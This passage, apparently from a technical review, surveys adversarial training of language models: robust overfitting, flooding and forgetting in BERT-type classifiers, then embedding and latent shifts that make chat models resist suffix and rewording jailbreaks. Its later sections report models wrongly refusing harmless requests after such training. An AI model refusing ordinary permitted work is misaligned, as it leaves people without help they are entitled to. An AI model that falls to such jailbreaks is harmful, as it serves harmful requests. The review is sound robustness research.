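A model can also get an example wrong because the label is doubtful. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, argue that adversarial training creates doubtful labels even in clean data. The perturbed copy of an image keeps the original's label, although the perturbation may have made the image more ambiguous. If one in ten people would now label each image differently, treating the original labels as certain is equivalent to training with at least 10% of the labels wrong.

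They prove a lower bound on this noise. For small radii, the bound grows with the radius and with how ambiguous the original examples are, but it does not guarantee any noise if every original label is certain. In an experiment on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, they computed adversarial shifts once, kept them fixed, and trained a new network on the shifted images in the ordinary way. The network clearly overfitted when the radius was large. Random noise with a much larger radius did not produce this overfitting, so changing the images was not enough to cause it.

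For text, the size of this effect depends on the radius. SMART's shifts are too short to bring an embedding closer to another word than to its own, so the original label presumably still holds and the shifts should add almost no label noise. The long FreeLB++ search that ended in different words could add a lot of label noise.

Label smoothing is a simple way to make training targets less certain. With K possible labels, it gives the assigned label a target probability of 1 − α + α/K and each other label α/K, instead of 1 and 0. Yang, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *In and Out-of-Domain Text Adversarial Robustness via Label Smoothing*, used α = 0.45, which gives targets of 0.775 and 0.225 for two labels.

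In the worked case, label smoothing reduces the pull of the misclassified point at (0.3, 0.3) from 0.599 to 0.374, more than A3T does. But it also halves the pull of the correctly classified point at (0.6, 0.6), from 0.450 to 0.225, because it makes the model less confident on all examples, not just those likely to cause overfitting.

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT with smoothed labels but without embedding shifts. The table shows clean accuracy and attack success rates as percentages. SemAttack is a word-substitution attack that, unlike TextFooler, uses the model's gradients.

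| Dataset | Clean, ordinary | Clean, smoothed | TextFooler, ordinary | TextFooler, smoothed | SemAttack, ordinary | SemAttack, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.0 | 92.1 | 96.4 | 88.9 | 86.4 | 54.1 |
| AG News | 94.8 | 94.7 | 88.3 | 77.5 | 52.7 | 30.5 |
| Yelp | 97.7 | 97.7 | 99.3 | 92.9 | 93.6 | 36.2 |
| SNLI | 89.6 | 89.2 | 96.5 | 96.2 | 99.1 | 91.9 |

Clean accuracy hardly changed, so smoothing alone neither caused nor reduced overfitting here. Results on text from a different source were mixed. The accuracy of a model trained on SNLI fell from 73.4% to 72.1% on MNLI, while that of a model trained on MR rose slightly on SST-2. These results don't show whether smoothing would recover accuracy lost to embedding shifts. The nearest evidence comes from images, where *A3T* also tests a version with label smoothing and per-example radii. Under AutoAttack, this version scored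 3.5 points above plain A3T and came within 0.2 points of the most robust method in the comparison, which suggests that the remedies address partly different problems.

The lower attack success rates need a further check, because a change in confidence can make a model look robust when it is not. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) rescaled the scores of a DeBERTa film-review classifier so that it was almost 100% confident in every answer. Its answers stayed the same, but accuracy under TextFooler rose from 17.8% to 54.4%, because the attack could no longer use the scores to find which word changes were helping. Making the model extremely unconfident had a smaller effect, raising accuracy to 21.0% under TextFooler and from 20.1% to 32.2% under an attack that changes characters.

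Smoothed models are far less extreme. On SST-2, BERT's average confidence on successfully attacked texts fell from 78% to 64% under TextFooler, so the gains against TextFooler may be mostly real. The much larger gains against SemAttack are more doubtful, because smoothing could weaken the gradients that guide the attack without removing the words that would fool the model. Raina and colleagues recommend rescaling a model's confidence before attacking it, which would show whether the gains come from real robustness or from weakened gradients.

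## Memorising perturbations and forgetting pre-training

In robust overfitting, a model gets worse on attacked test examples while it keeps improving on attacked training examples. Misclassified examples do not seem to be the main cause. For language models, researchers have suggested that the model memorises the perturbed training examples, or that fitting them erases useful knowledge from pre-training. The direct evidence for both explanations is incomplete, and most of it comes from work on BERT-type models between 2021 and 2023.

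### Robust overfitting in image models

In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) identified the problem in image classifiers. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, dividing the learning rate by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Shortly after the first reduction, the network misclassified 43.2% of attacked test images. By the end of training this had risen to 51.4%, although its error on attacked training images had kept falling. Clean error fell slightly over the same period, so monitoring only clean accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

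| Dataset (L∞ bound) | Robust error, best epoch | Robust error, end | Clean error, best epoch | Clean error, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3% | 45.9% |
| ImageNet | 62.7% | 85.5% | 37.0% | 50.5% |

"Best epoch" here means the one with the lowest robust error. On ImageNet clean accuracy fell too, so the two problems can occur together.

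The best remedy was to stop early. With a smaller network, Rice and colleagues held back 1,000 training images and kept the version of the model that did best on them. Its robust error on the test images was 46.9%, close to the lowest value during the run (46.7%). Training to the end gave 55.2% with weight decay and 48.8% with the better of two data augmentation methods. Early stopping also gave plain PGD training a robust error of 42.3%, about the same as the 43.4% published for TRADES, so some of the apparent progress from newer methods came from stopping training at a good point.

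Robust overfitting differs from "catastrophic overfitting", in which a model learns to resist only the weak, single-step attack used in training. A stronger attack on the training images reveals catastrophic overfitting but not robust overfitting, because a model with robust overfitting does resist attacks on those images.

Robust overfitting is not inevitable in theory either. *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (Shi, Liu and Cao, 2024) proves that there are large networks that fit attacked training data almost perfectly and still do well on attacked test data. The proof requires good-quality data, well-separated classes and a suitable perturbation radius. It does not show that training will find these networks.

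### A rising loss on SST-2

*Exploring Robust Overfitting for Pre-trained Language Models* (Zhu and Rao, 2023) looked for the same pattern in text. Zhu and Rao fine-tuned BERT-base on SST-2 for 100 epochs, far longer than usual, with FreeLB, TAVAT and InfoBERT, each using ten ascent steps. InfoBERT combines embedding shifts with penalties from information theory. They measured robustness by attacking the embeddings with ten steps of PGD.

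The loss on attacked training sentences fell to nearly zero within a few epochs. The loss on attacked test sentences rose throughout training with all three methods, so by this measure the best model would be the one from the start of fine-tuning. Early stopping therefore helps less here than in the image experiments, where the error fell at first.

The three methods did not lower clean accuracy. In a separate set of runs, they scored between 92.3% and 92.7% on unaltered SST-2 sentences, against 92.0% for ordinary fine-tuning. Zhu and Rao also found a rising test loss on AG News and with DeBERTa-v3, but they do not show the test loss of ordinary fine-tuning over 100 epochs. If that loss also rises, much of the effect would come from training too long on one task and not from the perturbations.

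### What repeated attacks show about memorisation

Zhu and Rao attribute the rising loss to memorisation. To test this, they attacked the SST-2 training sentences again after each epoch, starting each search from a new random shift. Models trained with FreeLB and TAVAT still classified nearly all the sentences correctly. InfoBERT's accuracy on them declined, so its rising test loss is not purely robust overfitting.

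Zhu and Rao then varied the number of steps in the new attack. The attack mostly failed with up to about ten steps, the number used in training. With more steps, the loss rose sharply and accuracy dropped. They conclude that the models had overfitted to the attack used in training.

A simpler explanation is that more steps allow a larger shift. In the comparison of defences, each step had a length of 0.01 and the radius was 1. Ten steps can therefore move the embeddings at most 0.1 from the starting point, while 30 steps can move them up to 0.3, and the radius never limits either search. A model that resists shifts of 0.1 will not necessarily resist shifts three times as long, whether or not it has memorised anything.

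The new random starts count slightly against memorisation in the narrowest sense. If a model had learned only the exact shifted points it saw in training, a fresh search should sometimes find a harmful point nearby. Instead, the models resisted attacks throughout the region that the search could reach around each training sentence, but this resistance did not extend to new sentences.

Random labels provide a clearer test, because a model can fit them only by memorising. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained a large network on CIFAR-10 images with random labels. TRADES reached nearly 100% accuracy on the training images, with and without an attack. PGD training did not converge, even though it fits the true labels easily.

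Dong, Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the clean loss in TRADES, which lets the network memorise the unaltered images first. PGD training has no such term, and its gradients are less stable because a small change in the weights can produce a different worst-case perturbation. When they started PGD training with the clean loss and gradually replaced it with the adversarial one, it also fitted the random labels. Large networks can therefore memorise attacked examples, but how easily depends on the training method. Zhu and Rao did not run this test on text. FreeLB, like PGD training, has no separate clean loss, but it starts from a pre-trained model, so the image result may not apply to it.

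According to the image study, robust overfitting comes from memorising labels with complete certainty. This explanation resembles the argument that perturbations make labels doubtful, and it suggests that limiting the model's confidence could help. Data augmentation, weight decay and dropout did little to stop the networks from memorising.

### A higher loss without lower accuracy

Loss and accuracy can move apart, because the loss depends on how confident the model is when it is wrong. Take a two-label classifier that gets 80% of attacked sentences right:

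| Confidence in every answer | Accuracy | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 0.50 |
| 95% | 80% | 0.64 |
| 99.3% | 80% | 1.00 |

The loss doubles although not one answer changes.

Something similar happened in Zhu and Rao's shorter FreeLB runs, which lasted about ten epochs. With dropout rates of 0.1 to 0.4, the loss under attack ranged from roughly 0.5 to 1.0, while accuracy under attack stayed between about 75% and 85%. Much of the rise in loss therefore probably reflects overconfident mistakes. With DeBERTa-v3 on SST-2, accuracy under attack never fell below about 90%, although the loss also rose. Accuracy varied more in the 100-epoch runs, so overconfidence may not explain all of the deterioration.

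A model can become overconfident without being trained on perturbations. Raina and colleagues found that DeBERTa's average confidence on short film reviews was 97.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and 97.6% after PGD training, although both models were right less than 90% of the time. On reviews altered by a word-substitution attack, average confidence was 86.0% and 87.3% respectively. PGD training made little difference to confidence in either case.

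### Dropout, weight decay and flooding

Zhu and Rao tried three regularisers with FreeLB. Raising the dropout rate from 0.1 to 0.4 lowered the test loss under attack, but the loss still rose from epoch to epoch and accuracy under attack fell. At rates of 0.7 to 0.9 the loss declined during training but stayed above about 0.68, close to the 0.69 loss of a model that gives both labels equal probability. Heavy dropout seems to have prevented overfitting by stopping the model from learning much at all.

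Weight decay adds a penalty on large weights to the loss:

J + (λ / 2N) × Σw²,

where J is the original loss, N is the number of training examples and λ sets the strength. Zhu and Rao varied λ from 0.01 to 100. Values of 5 and 10 reduced the loss in later epochs but did not stop it rising. Small values hardly affected accuracy under attack, and large ones reduced it.

Flooding worked better. It replaces the training loss J with

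|J − b| + b,

where b is a floor that the researcher chooses. Suppose b is 0.1 and the loss has fallen to 0.04. The new loss is |0.04 − 0.1| + 0.1, or 0.16. If J fell further to 0.03, the new loss would rise to 0.17, while if J rose to 0.05, it would drop to 0.15. Gradient descent therefore reverses and makes the model fit the training data slightly less well. Once J is above 0.1, the formula gives J itself and ordinary training resumes. A loss of 0.04 corresponds to a probability of about 96% for the correct label, and a loss of 0.1 to about 90%, so flooding keeps the model from becoming nearly certain of its training labels.

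With b = 0.1, the test loss under attack stayed low over 100 epochs for all three training methods, and accuracy under attack improved. Among floors from 0 to 0.5 tested with FreeLB, 0.2 gave the lowest loss. Part of the reduction in loss is almost automatic, since a less confident model has a smaller loss on its mistakes. The improvement in accuracy is better evidence that flooding does more than correct the model's confidence.

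A single floor also applies equally to easy and hard examples. To address this, *AdaFlood* (Bae, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) sets a separate floor for each training example according to its difficulty. The method is meant to improve accuracy on new data, not robustness.

### Results against changed words

Zhu and Rao also attacked the models with TextFooler, using BERT-base for SST-2 and DeBERTa-v3 for AG News. The table shows the percentage of texts classified correctly, with b = 0.1 wherever flooding was used.

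| Training | SST-2, clean | SST-2, TextFooler | AG News, clean | AG News, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.97 | 7.00 | 93.10 | 12.60 |
| FreeLB | 92.32 | 8.94 | 95.20 | 26.00 |
| FreeLB + flooding | 92.66 | 11.93 | 94.70 | 26.60 |
| TAVAT | 92.66 | 14.56 | 91.90 | 25.60 |
| TAVAT + flooding | 93.58 | 11.24 | 93.58 | 21.10 |
| InfoBERT | 92.32 | 6.31 | 93.90 | 27.50 |
| InfoBERT + flooding | 93.35 | 6.77 | 94.90 | 29.50 |

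Flooding helped FreeLB and InfoBERT on both datasets and made TAVAT less robust on both. All the results come from single runs, and the SST-2 test set has only 872 sentences. With flooding, FreeLB classified 26 more of them correctly and InfoBERT four more. TAVAT's clean accuracy with flooding on AG News looks like a copying error. It is 93.58%, the same as on SST-2, while every other AG News figure is a multiple of 0.1%.

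Reducing robust overfitting to shifted embeddings therefore did not reliably make the models more resistant to changed words. Zhu and Rao acknowledge this gap but do not explain the TAVAT result.

### Flooding without adversarial training

Researchers disagree about whether flooding helps without embedding shifts. Flooding-X, introduced in 2022, uses flooding alone, and its developers report better robustness. Zhu and Rao tested three loss floors with BERT on SST-2. Accuracy under TextFooler attacks was 4.9%, 7.5% and 4.1%, compared with 7.0% without flooding.

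Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, included Flooding-X in a larger comparison. The table gives accuracy under TextFooler in per cent.

| Dataset | BERT, ordinary | BERT, flooding | RoBERTa, ordinary | RoBERTa, flooding | DeBERTa-v3, ordinary | DeBERTa-v3, flooding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 6.59 | 11.64 | 7.80 | 5.44 | 8.57 | 7.36 |
| MR | 3.94 | 5.44 | 6.75 | 7.79 | 9.94 | 6.66 |
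| MRPC | 2.32 | 7.48 | 6.09 | 4.75 | 2.96 | 3.30 |
| SciTail | 44.45 | 49.62 | 42.80 | 43.32 | 47.04 | 46.28 |

Wang and Lin agree with Zhu and Rao because flooding did worse than most other defences, but their own BERT results support the original claim. Flooding improved BERT's accuracy under both TextFooler and TextBugger on all four datasets, though it lowered clean accuracy on three. On SST-2 it protected BERT against TextFooler better than PGD, FreeLB or TAVAT did. With RoBERTa and DeBERTa-v3, however, flooding lowered accuracy under attack in 11 of 16 comparisons.

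The two studies still conflict on BERT and SST-2. They used different versions of the dataset, with 67,349 training examples in one and 6,920 in the other. A regulariser may help more with the smaller set, but neither study tests this.

Methods that target confidence directly scored much higher. Dividing BERT's output scores by 10 during training raised its accuracy under TextFooler on SST-2 from 6.6% to 41.6%. These gains need checking because, if the division stops after training, the output scores become ten times as large, and such extreme confidence can prevent TextFooler from finding a model's weaknesses. Wang and Lin used the attack's default settings and do not report rescaling the scores before the attack.

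Raina and colleagues found that training itself can cause such overconfidence. When they normalised the gradients during PGD training, DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler rose from 19.9% to 58.0%, while clean accuracy barely changed. Gains of this kind largely disappeared once they corrected the models' confidence. A model can therefore do better under word attacks while becoming more overconfident, so its loss can rise even as the attack success rate falls.

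### Forgetting during adversarial fine-tuning

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier knowledge when a network learns something new. *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2021) argues that perturbations make it worse. Perturbed inputs do not resemble the text used in pre-training, so fitting them moves the weights further from their pre-trained values. Adversarial fine-tuning also needs several times as many updates, which gives the weights more time to drift.

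To support this, Dong, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on IMDB and measured the distance between its fine-tuned and pre-trained weights. The distance grew throughout adversarial fine-tuning, and a heavier smoothness penalty made the final distance larger. But weights can move a long way without the model losing anything useful, and the researchers call this distance an imperfect measure. A more direct test would check whether the fine-tuned model can still predict hidden words as well as the pre-trained model.

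Their method, Robust Informative Fine-Tuning (RIFT), keeps a frozen copy of the pre-trained model. The copy turns each original text into a vector, and the model in training turns the attacked version into another. RIFT then rewards the model if its vector for a text resembles the frozen copy's vector for the same text more than those for other texts with the same label. For text i, the extra loss is

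−ln( e^f(i, i) / Σⱼ e^f(i, j) ),

where f(i, j) is the similarity between the trained model's vector for attacked text i and the frozen model's vector for original text j. The similarity is a cosine, computed after a further transformation of both vectors and divided by 0.2.

In a batch of three texts, suppose the cosine is 0.8 for the matching text and 0.4 for the other two. The values of f are 4, 2 and 2, and the loss is 0.24. If all three cosines were equal, the loss would be ln 3, or 1.10. A low loss therefore means the model still distinguishes between texts as the pre-trained model did. RIFT compares only texts with the same label because the classifier has to push texts with different labels apart anyway. Without this restriction, BERT's accuracy under attack fell by 0.7 to 2.2 points.

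Dong, Lin and colleagues shifted each word's embedding within the convex hull of its synonyms. The table compares adversarial training with and without RIFT's extra loss. The genetic attack evolves a population of reworded texts until the model misclassifies one.

| Model and dataset | Clean, ordinary | Clean, adversarial | Clean, RIFT | Genetic attack, ordinary | Genetic attack, adversarial | Genetic attack, RIFT |
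|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, IMDB | 93.1 | 74.6 | 78.3 | 38.1 | 74.8 | 77.2 |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | 94.9 | 80.1 | 84.2 | 42.1 | 70.3 | 73.5 |
| BERT, SNLI | 89.2 | 79.4 | 80.5 | 40.1 | 75.7 | 77.5 |
| RoBERTa, SNLI | 91.3 | 87.1 | 87.9 | 43.4 | 82.6 | 83.5 |

RIFT improved both clean accuracy and robustness in every row, but it recovered only 11% to 28% of the clean accuracy lost through adversarial training. Either RIFT prevents only a small part of the forgetting, or most of the loss has another cause, plausibly the smoothness penalty. The researchers chose the penalty's weight, 10 on IMDB and 5 on SNLI, to maximise robustness. In *Searching for an Effective Defender*, training with the same kind of convex hull lowered BERT's clean accuracy on IMDB by only about four points.

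RIFT's reported gain of 3.7 points in clean accuracy for BERT on IMDB may also be too high. Another table in the same paper lists the adversarial baseline's clean accuracy as 78.1% instead of 74.6%, which would reduce the gain to 0.2 points. The higher figure is more plausible because the baseline scored 74.8% under the genetic attack, and an attack cannot raise accuracy on the same texts.

Two simpler remedies keep the weights themselves close to their pre-trained values. One penalises the distance from those values, and the other, Mixout, resets a random share of the weights to them at each update. Neither consistently improved clean accuracy or robustness. This result fits the view that distance is a poor measure of forgetting, but it also weakens the paper's evidence, which relies on that distance.

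### Updating only some of the weights

Another approach is to change fewer weights. *ROSE* (2022) blocks updates that seem to reflect superficial features of the training data. *ROAST* (Kim, Mao and colleagues, 2023) combines selective updates with embedding shifts. Its loss is the sum of the losses on the original and shifted text, plus a smoothness penalty.

During each epoch, ROAST adds up each weight's squared gradients and ranks the weights by their totals. Higher-ranked weights are more likely to be updated in the next epoch. The probability rises smoothly around a threshold, which the researchers set between the 60th and 95th percentiles. With a threshold at the 90th percentile and the steepest setting, a weight at the 95th percentile has a 73% chance of changing at each step, compared with about 0.03% for one in the middle of the ranking. ROAST can also enlarge the updates that do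 happen to keep the average update the same.

Kim and colleagues tested RoBERTa-large with three random seeds. The out-of-distribution scores are averages over several other datasets for the same task. The adversarial texts include examples written by people and sentences that TextFooler had altered to fool other models. These texts were the same for every model, so they are a weaker test than a new attack on each model would be.

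| Training | SST-2, clean | SST-2, out-of-distribution | SST-2, adversarial texts | MNLI, clean | MNLI, out-of-distribution | MNLI, adversarial texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.29 | 91.79 | 66.30 | 89.97 | 64.31 | 48.60 |
| Embedding shifts only | 96.48 | 91.75 | 69.90 | 90.24 | 64.23 | 50.20 |
| Selective updates only | 96.67 | 91.99 | 70.25 | – | – | – |
| FreeLB | 96.33 | 91.94 | 70.06 | 90.27 | 64.94 | 49.48 |
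| RIFT | 96.41 | 89.55 | 70.67 | 89.73 | 62.33 | 53.26 |
| ROAST | 96.87 | 92.38 | 72.57 | 90.64 | 63.95 | 51.33 |
| ROAST, random weights | 96.22 | 92.25 | 72.68 | 90.65 | 64.13 | 50.98 |

ROAST does best or nearly best on SST-2. On MNLI it improves accuracy on clean and adversarial texts, but not on out-of-distribution texts. RIFT lowers out-of-distribution accuracy by about two points on both tasks, which is surprising for a method meant to preserve general knowledge.

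On SST-2, selective updates alone helped about as much as shifts alone, and combining them helped more. Limiting the updates is therefore useful in its own right, and its benefit does not show that the shifts had caused forgetting. Which weights change also seems to matter little for accuracy. When Kim and colleagues ranked the weights at random, accuracy on adversarial texts and on other datasets was almost the same as with ROAST's own ranking, although clean accuracy on SST-2 fell by 0.65 points. They still judge random ranking to be clearly worse, because its average relative improvement over ordinary fine-tuning was 14.9% instead of 18.4% on sentiment and 1.7% instead of 7.6% on entailment. That average also covers how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy and how well it recognises unfamiliar kinds of text.

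Their most direct evidence for the forgetting argument is that stronger adversarial training made the model's internal vectors less similar to those of the pre-trained model. ROAST reduced this change. But the similarity stayed at roughly 0.85 or higher, on a scale where 1 means the same structure, so most of the structure from pre-training remained.

LoRA leaves the original weights fixed, so it might limit forgetting in the same way. Cohen and colleagues found a much larger gain from embedding shifts with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, but their LoRA baselines may not have finished learning.

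*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* provides recent but indirect evidence about forgetting, from other kinds of model. The models' effectiveness and their loss on unaltered held-out text suggest that adversarial training often preserves ordinary performance, which would be unlikely if it routinely erased useful knowledge. But stronger PGD training did not reliably make reward models, which score the quality of answers, more resistant to inserted text.

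## Chat models trained to refuse harmful requests

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but attackers can often get round this by rewording a request or adding text to it. Since 2024, researchers have tried to make refusals more robust by shifting the embeddings of harmful requests during training. They call this continuous adversarial training because embeddings, unlike words, can be changed by any amount. This training makes most models much harder to attack, especially with added text, but it can also make them answer ordinary requests less well or wrongly refuse them. Estimates of this loss of utility range from slight to severe, partly because researchers measure it in different ways.

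### A shift towards a harmful answer

A classifier can be trained on any shift in the word embeddings that makes the correct label less likely. A chat model can answer in many ways, and most wrong answers are harmless, so continuous adversarial training picks a specific harmful answer and searches for the shift that makes it more likely. The model then learns to refuse despite that shift.

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, introduced two versions, CAT and CAPO. Each harmful training example consists of a request x, a harmful answer h and a safe answer s, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that." Ten gradient steps find the shift δ that makes h likelier, with a separate L2 limit on each token. For the three models with 7 billion weights, the limit was 5% to 7.5% of the average embedding's length. CAT then adjusts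 the weights to lower

−0.5 × log p(s | x + δ) + 0.5 × log p(h | x + δ) − log p(a | q).

- The first term, the "toward" loss, falls as the refusal becomes likelier.
- The second, the "away" loss, falls as the harmful answer becomes less likely.
- The third, the utility loss, is the usual loss on a good answer a to an ordinary request q, with no shift.

Without the utility loss, a model could satisfy the objective by refusing everything. For every harmful example, CAT uses seven ordinary ones from a collection of chat dialogues.

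The away loss also needs a limit. Suppose a model gives the refusal a probability of 90% and the harmful answer 1%. Making the refusal certain would lower the toward loss by only 0.11, before weighting. Cutting the harmful answer to 0.1% would lower the away loss by 2.3, and cutting it to 0.01% would lower it by another 2.3. Training can continue like this indefinitely, although the later gains make no practical difference. Xhonneux and colleagues found that models trained too far in this direction stopped answering harmless requests. They therefore almost switch off the away loss once it drops below −5, and the toward loss once it drops below 0.5. (Their printed formula does the opposite and switches off the losses above these values, which looks like a slip.)

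CAPO needs no ordinary examples. It compares the model in training, under attack, with the original model on the unshifted request. Let r be the logarithm of how many times likelier the refusal has become relative to the harmful answer. CAPO minimises

(r − 1/(2β))².

With β = 0.25, the target for r is 2, so the probability of the refusal relative to that of the harmful answer should rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. The loss increases again if r exceeds the target, which discourages extreme changes. But the loss is not computed on ordinary requests, so it protects utility only indirectly.

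### Attack success and utility

Xhonneux and colleagues tested five small chat models. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and MT-Bench rates chat answers out of 10. "Harmless answered" is the share of 40 simple requests, such as "Tell me a story", that the model did not refuse. The last two columns show how often two attacks succeeded on 40 harmful requests. The first attack adds a suffix to the request, and the second rewords it. R2D2 is an earlier method that trains on real suffix attacks.

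| Model | Training | MMLU | MT-Bench | Harmless answered | Suffix attack | Rewording attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | Original | 69.4% | 8.14 | 97.5% | 25% | 40% |
| Phi-3-mini | CAT | 67.3% | 7.39 | 65% | 5% | 40% |
| Phi-3-mini | CAPO | 67.2% | 7.53 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 2B | Original | 38.9% | 5.76 | 100% | 70% | 27.5% |
| Gemma 2B | CAT | 38.3% | 4.64 | 100% | 5% | 15% |
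| Gemma 2B | CAPO | 37.5% | 4.58 | 100% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| Mistral 7B | Original | 54.3% | 6.74 | 100% | 87.5% | 90% |
| Mistral 7B | CAT | 50.7% | 5.81 | 100% | 17.5% | 77.5% |
| Zephyr 7B | Original | 60.3% | 7.28 | 100% | 75% | 87.5% |
| Zephyr 7B | CAT | 56.7% | 5.51 | 99% | 5% | 10% |
| Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | 61.7% | 5.74 | 42.5% | 0% | 60% |
| Llama 2 7B | Original | 43.2% | 6.27 | 97.5% | 42.5% | 0% |
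| Llama 2 7B | CAT | 43.0% | 6.04 | 95% | 5% | 0% |

(The original table labels the Zephyr CAT row as CAPO, but the text and the training settings indicate CAT. Its 99% cannot be exact, since 40 requests allow only multiples of 2.5%.)

CAT made the suffix attack much less successful on every model. Its effect on the rewording attack's success rate ranged from a large drop on Zephyr to no change on Phi-3-mini. This resembles the gap between embedding and text robustness in classifiers. MT-Bench scores fell on all five models, by 0.2 to 1.8 points. Wrongful refusals rose sharply only on Phi-3-mini. On that model, CAPO caused far fewer of them than CAT and also stopped both attacks.

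CAPO's protection depends on the shifts. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma with CAPO's loss but no shifts, the suffix attack's success rate fell by 2.5 points, or one request in 40. With shifts from a single gradient step, it fell by 62.5 points. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under suffix attacks, but the p-value of 0.0075 implies that they calculated it from only four versions of Gemma.

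The main practical advantage is speed. By the paper's count, R2D2 needs about 166 million forward and backward passes, roughly 300 times as many as CAPO (0.55 million) and 700 times as many as CAT (0.23 million).

### Refusals that benchmarks miss

R2D2 has the highest MMLU score of the three Zephyr models but refused more than half of the simple harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues attribute this discrepancy to the chat template, the markers that software puts around a user's message. Chat services always use the template, but standard MMLU tests leave it out, so a model can refuse most requests in chat and still do well on MMLU.

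With the template switched on, none of the four original models tested this way refused any of 5,700 MMLU questions. Zephyr refused 308 after R2D2 and 217 after CAT, while the other CAT models each refused 5 to 20. One of the two CAPO models refused two questions and the other refused none.

Some models also learned to recognise the style of the harmful training requests, most of which are commands. R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" It also complied with a harmful request once the request was phrased politely. CAT did better on a set of polite harmful requests, cutting their success rate from 52.5% to 0% on Zephyr and from 42.5% to 15% on Mistral. CAPO raised the rate on Gemma from 5% to 10%.

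### Shifts in the inner layers

Latent adversarial training (LAT) shifts the vectors inside a network, either along with the word embeddings or instead of them. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) reason in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* that inner layers represent more abstract features, so training there may remove harmful behaviour more thoroughly. For Llama 2, they combined shifts to the embeddings with shifts at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, each with its own limit. As in CAT, the shifts make a harmful answer more likely, and training on a set of ordinary dialogues helps keep the model useful.

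For Llama 3 8B, they protected utility by penalising changes in the model's output on ordinary dialogues. The table gives means over three runs.

| Training | MMLU | MT-Bench | Harmless answered | Suffix attack | Rewording attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.8% | 8.39 | 100% | 19.7% | 8.9% |
| Refusal training, no shifts | 63.9% | 8.36 | 100% | 3.9% | 14.3% |
| Refusal training with shifts | 61.3% | 8.29 | 99.8% | 0.9% | 3.3% |

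Refusal training without embedding perturbations already stopped most suffix attacks, unlike in the Gemma test. Adding perturbations helped more against attacks that reworded the request than against suffix attacks. It lowered the MMLU score by 2.6 points but caused almost no additional wrongful refusals. On Llama 2, the share of harmless requests answered fell from 97.6% to 96.2%.

### A much higher cost in one 2026 study

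Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Personality Alignment*, report far greater damage from the same methods. Their Llama 2 model answered only 13% of ordinary requests after LAT. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 24.4% to 7.7%, and its MT-Bench score fell from 6.3 to 1.9. Its MMLU score fell only from 46.4% to 43.8%, so most of the damage again did not show up in multiple-choice scores.

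Other groups do not find such a collapse. The next table compares the share of harmless requests that Llama 2 answered in four studies, including *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026). Each study uses a different set of requests, except that Zhang, Birrell and colleagues reuse the 40 from the original CAT study.

| Study | Original | CAT | LAT |
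|---|---|---|---|
| Xhonneux and colleagues | 97.5% | 95% | – |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 97.6% | – | 96.2% |
| Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, released model | 100% | 92.5% | – |
| Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, retrained model | 100% | 97.5% | – |
| Le and colleagues | 78% | 67% | 13% |

In the tests by Le and colleagues, even the original model failed to answer 22% of the requests, so something in the set-up seems to cause refusals by itself. This may be the system prompt, an instruction that precedes the conversation. The one they list for the LAT baseline tells the model at length to avoid harmful, unethical or dangerous content. They do not say whether they trained the CAT and LAT models themselves or downloaded them, so a faulty copy is also possible. Another oddity is that the rewording attack succeeded more often against the CAT model (37%) than against the original Llama 2 (15%),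 whereas Xhonneux and colleagues measured 0% for both.

The results for Llama 3 are more plausible. With both methods, the share of ordinary requests it answered fell from 99% to 92%. GSM8K accuracy fell from 75.4% to 67.7% with CAT and to 45.8% with LAT, while MMLU accuracy fell by less than three points. A model has to write out its reasoning to solve GSM8K problems, so this may be a real drawback that earlier studies overlooked.

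Le and colleagues present these baselines alongside their own method, Latent Personality Alignment (LPA). LPA applies inner-layer shifts while training the model to agree or disagree with 66 statements about character, such as "I choose words with care". The training data contains no harmful requests. On Llama 3, LPA cut the suffix attack's success rate from 27% to 0% and kept GSM8K accuracy at 73.7%. On Llama 2, it preserved almost all utility but cut the attack's success rate only from 40% to 34%.

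The paper's summary overstates the contrast. It says that earlier methods degrade utility by 8% to 87%, which matches the result of subtracting the shares of requests answered, 92% and 13%, from 100%. That calculation counts the original model's refusals as damage. The summary also gives LPA's worst loss as 0.9%, but its MT-Bench score on Llama 3 fell from 7.9 to 7.3.

LPA does not solve wrongful refusal either. On a set of harmless prompts written to look harmful, the LAT model refused 99.6% and the LPA model 97.3%. Le and colleagues describe the lower rate as better calibration, but give no figure for the original model. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) reports that Llama 3 8B, with no further training, refused 67.2% of prompts from the same benchmark. The two selections of prompts may differ, but both methods seem to raise an already high refusal rate to nearly 100%.

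### A theory based on linear regression

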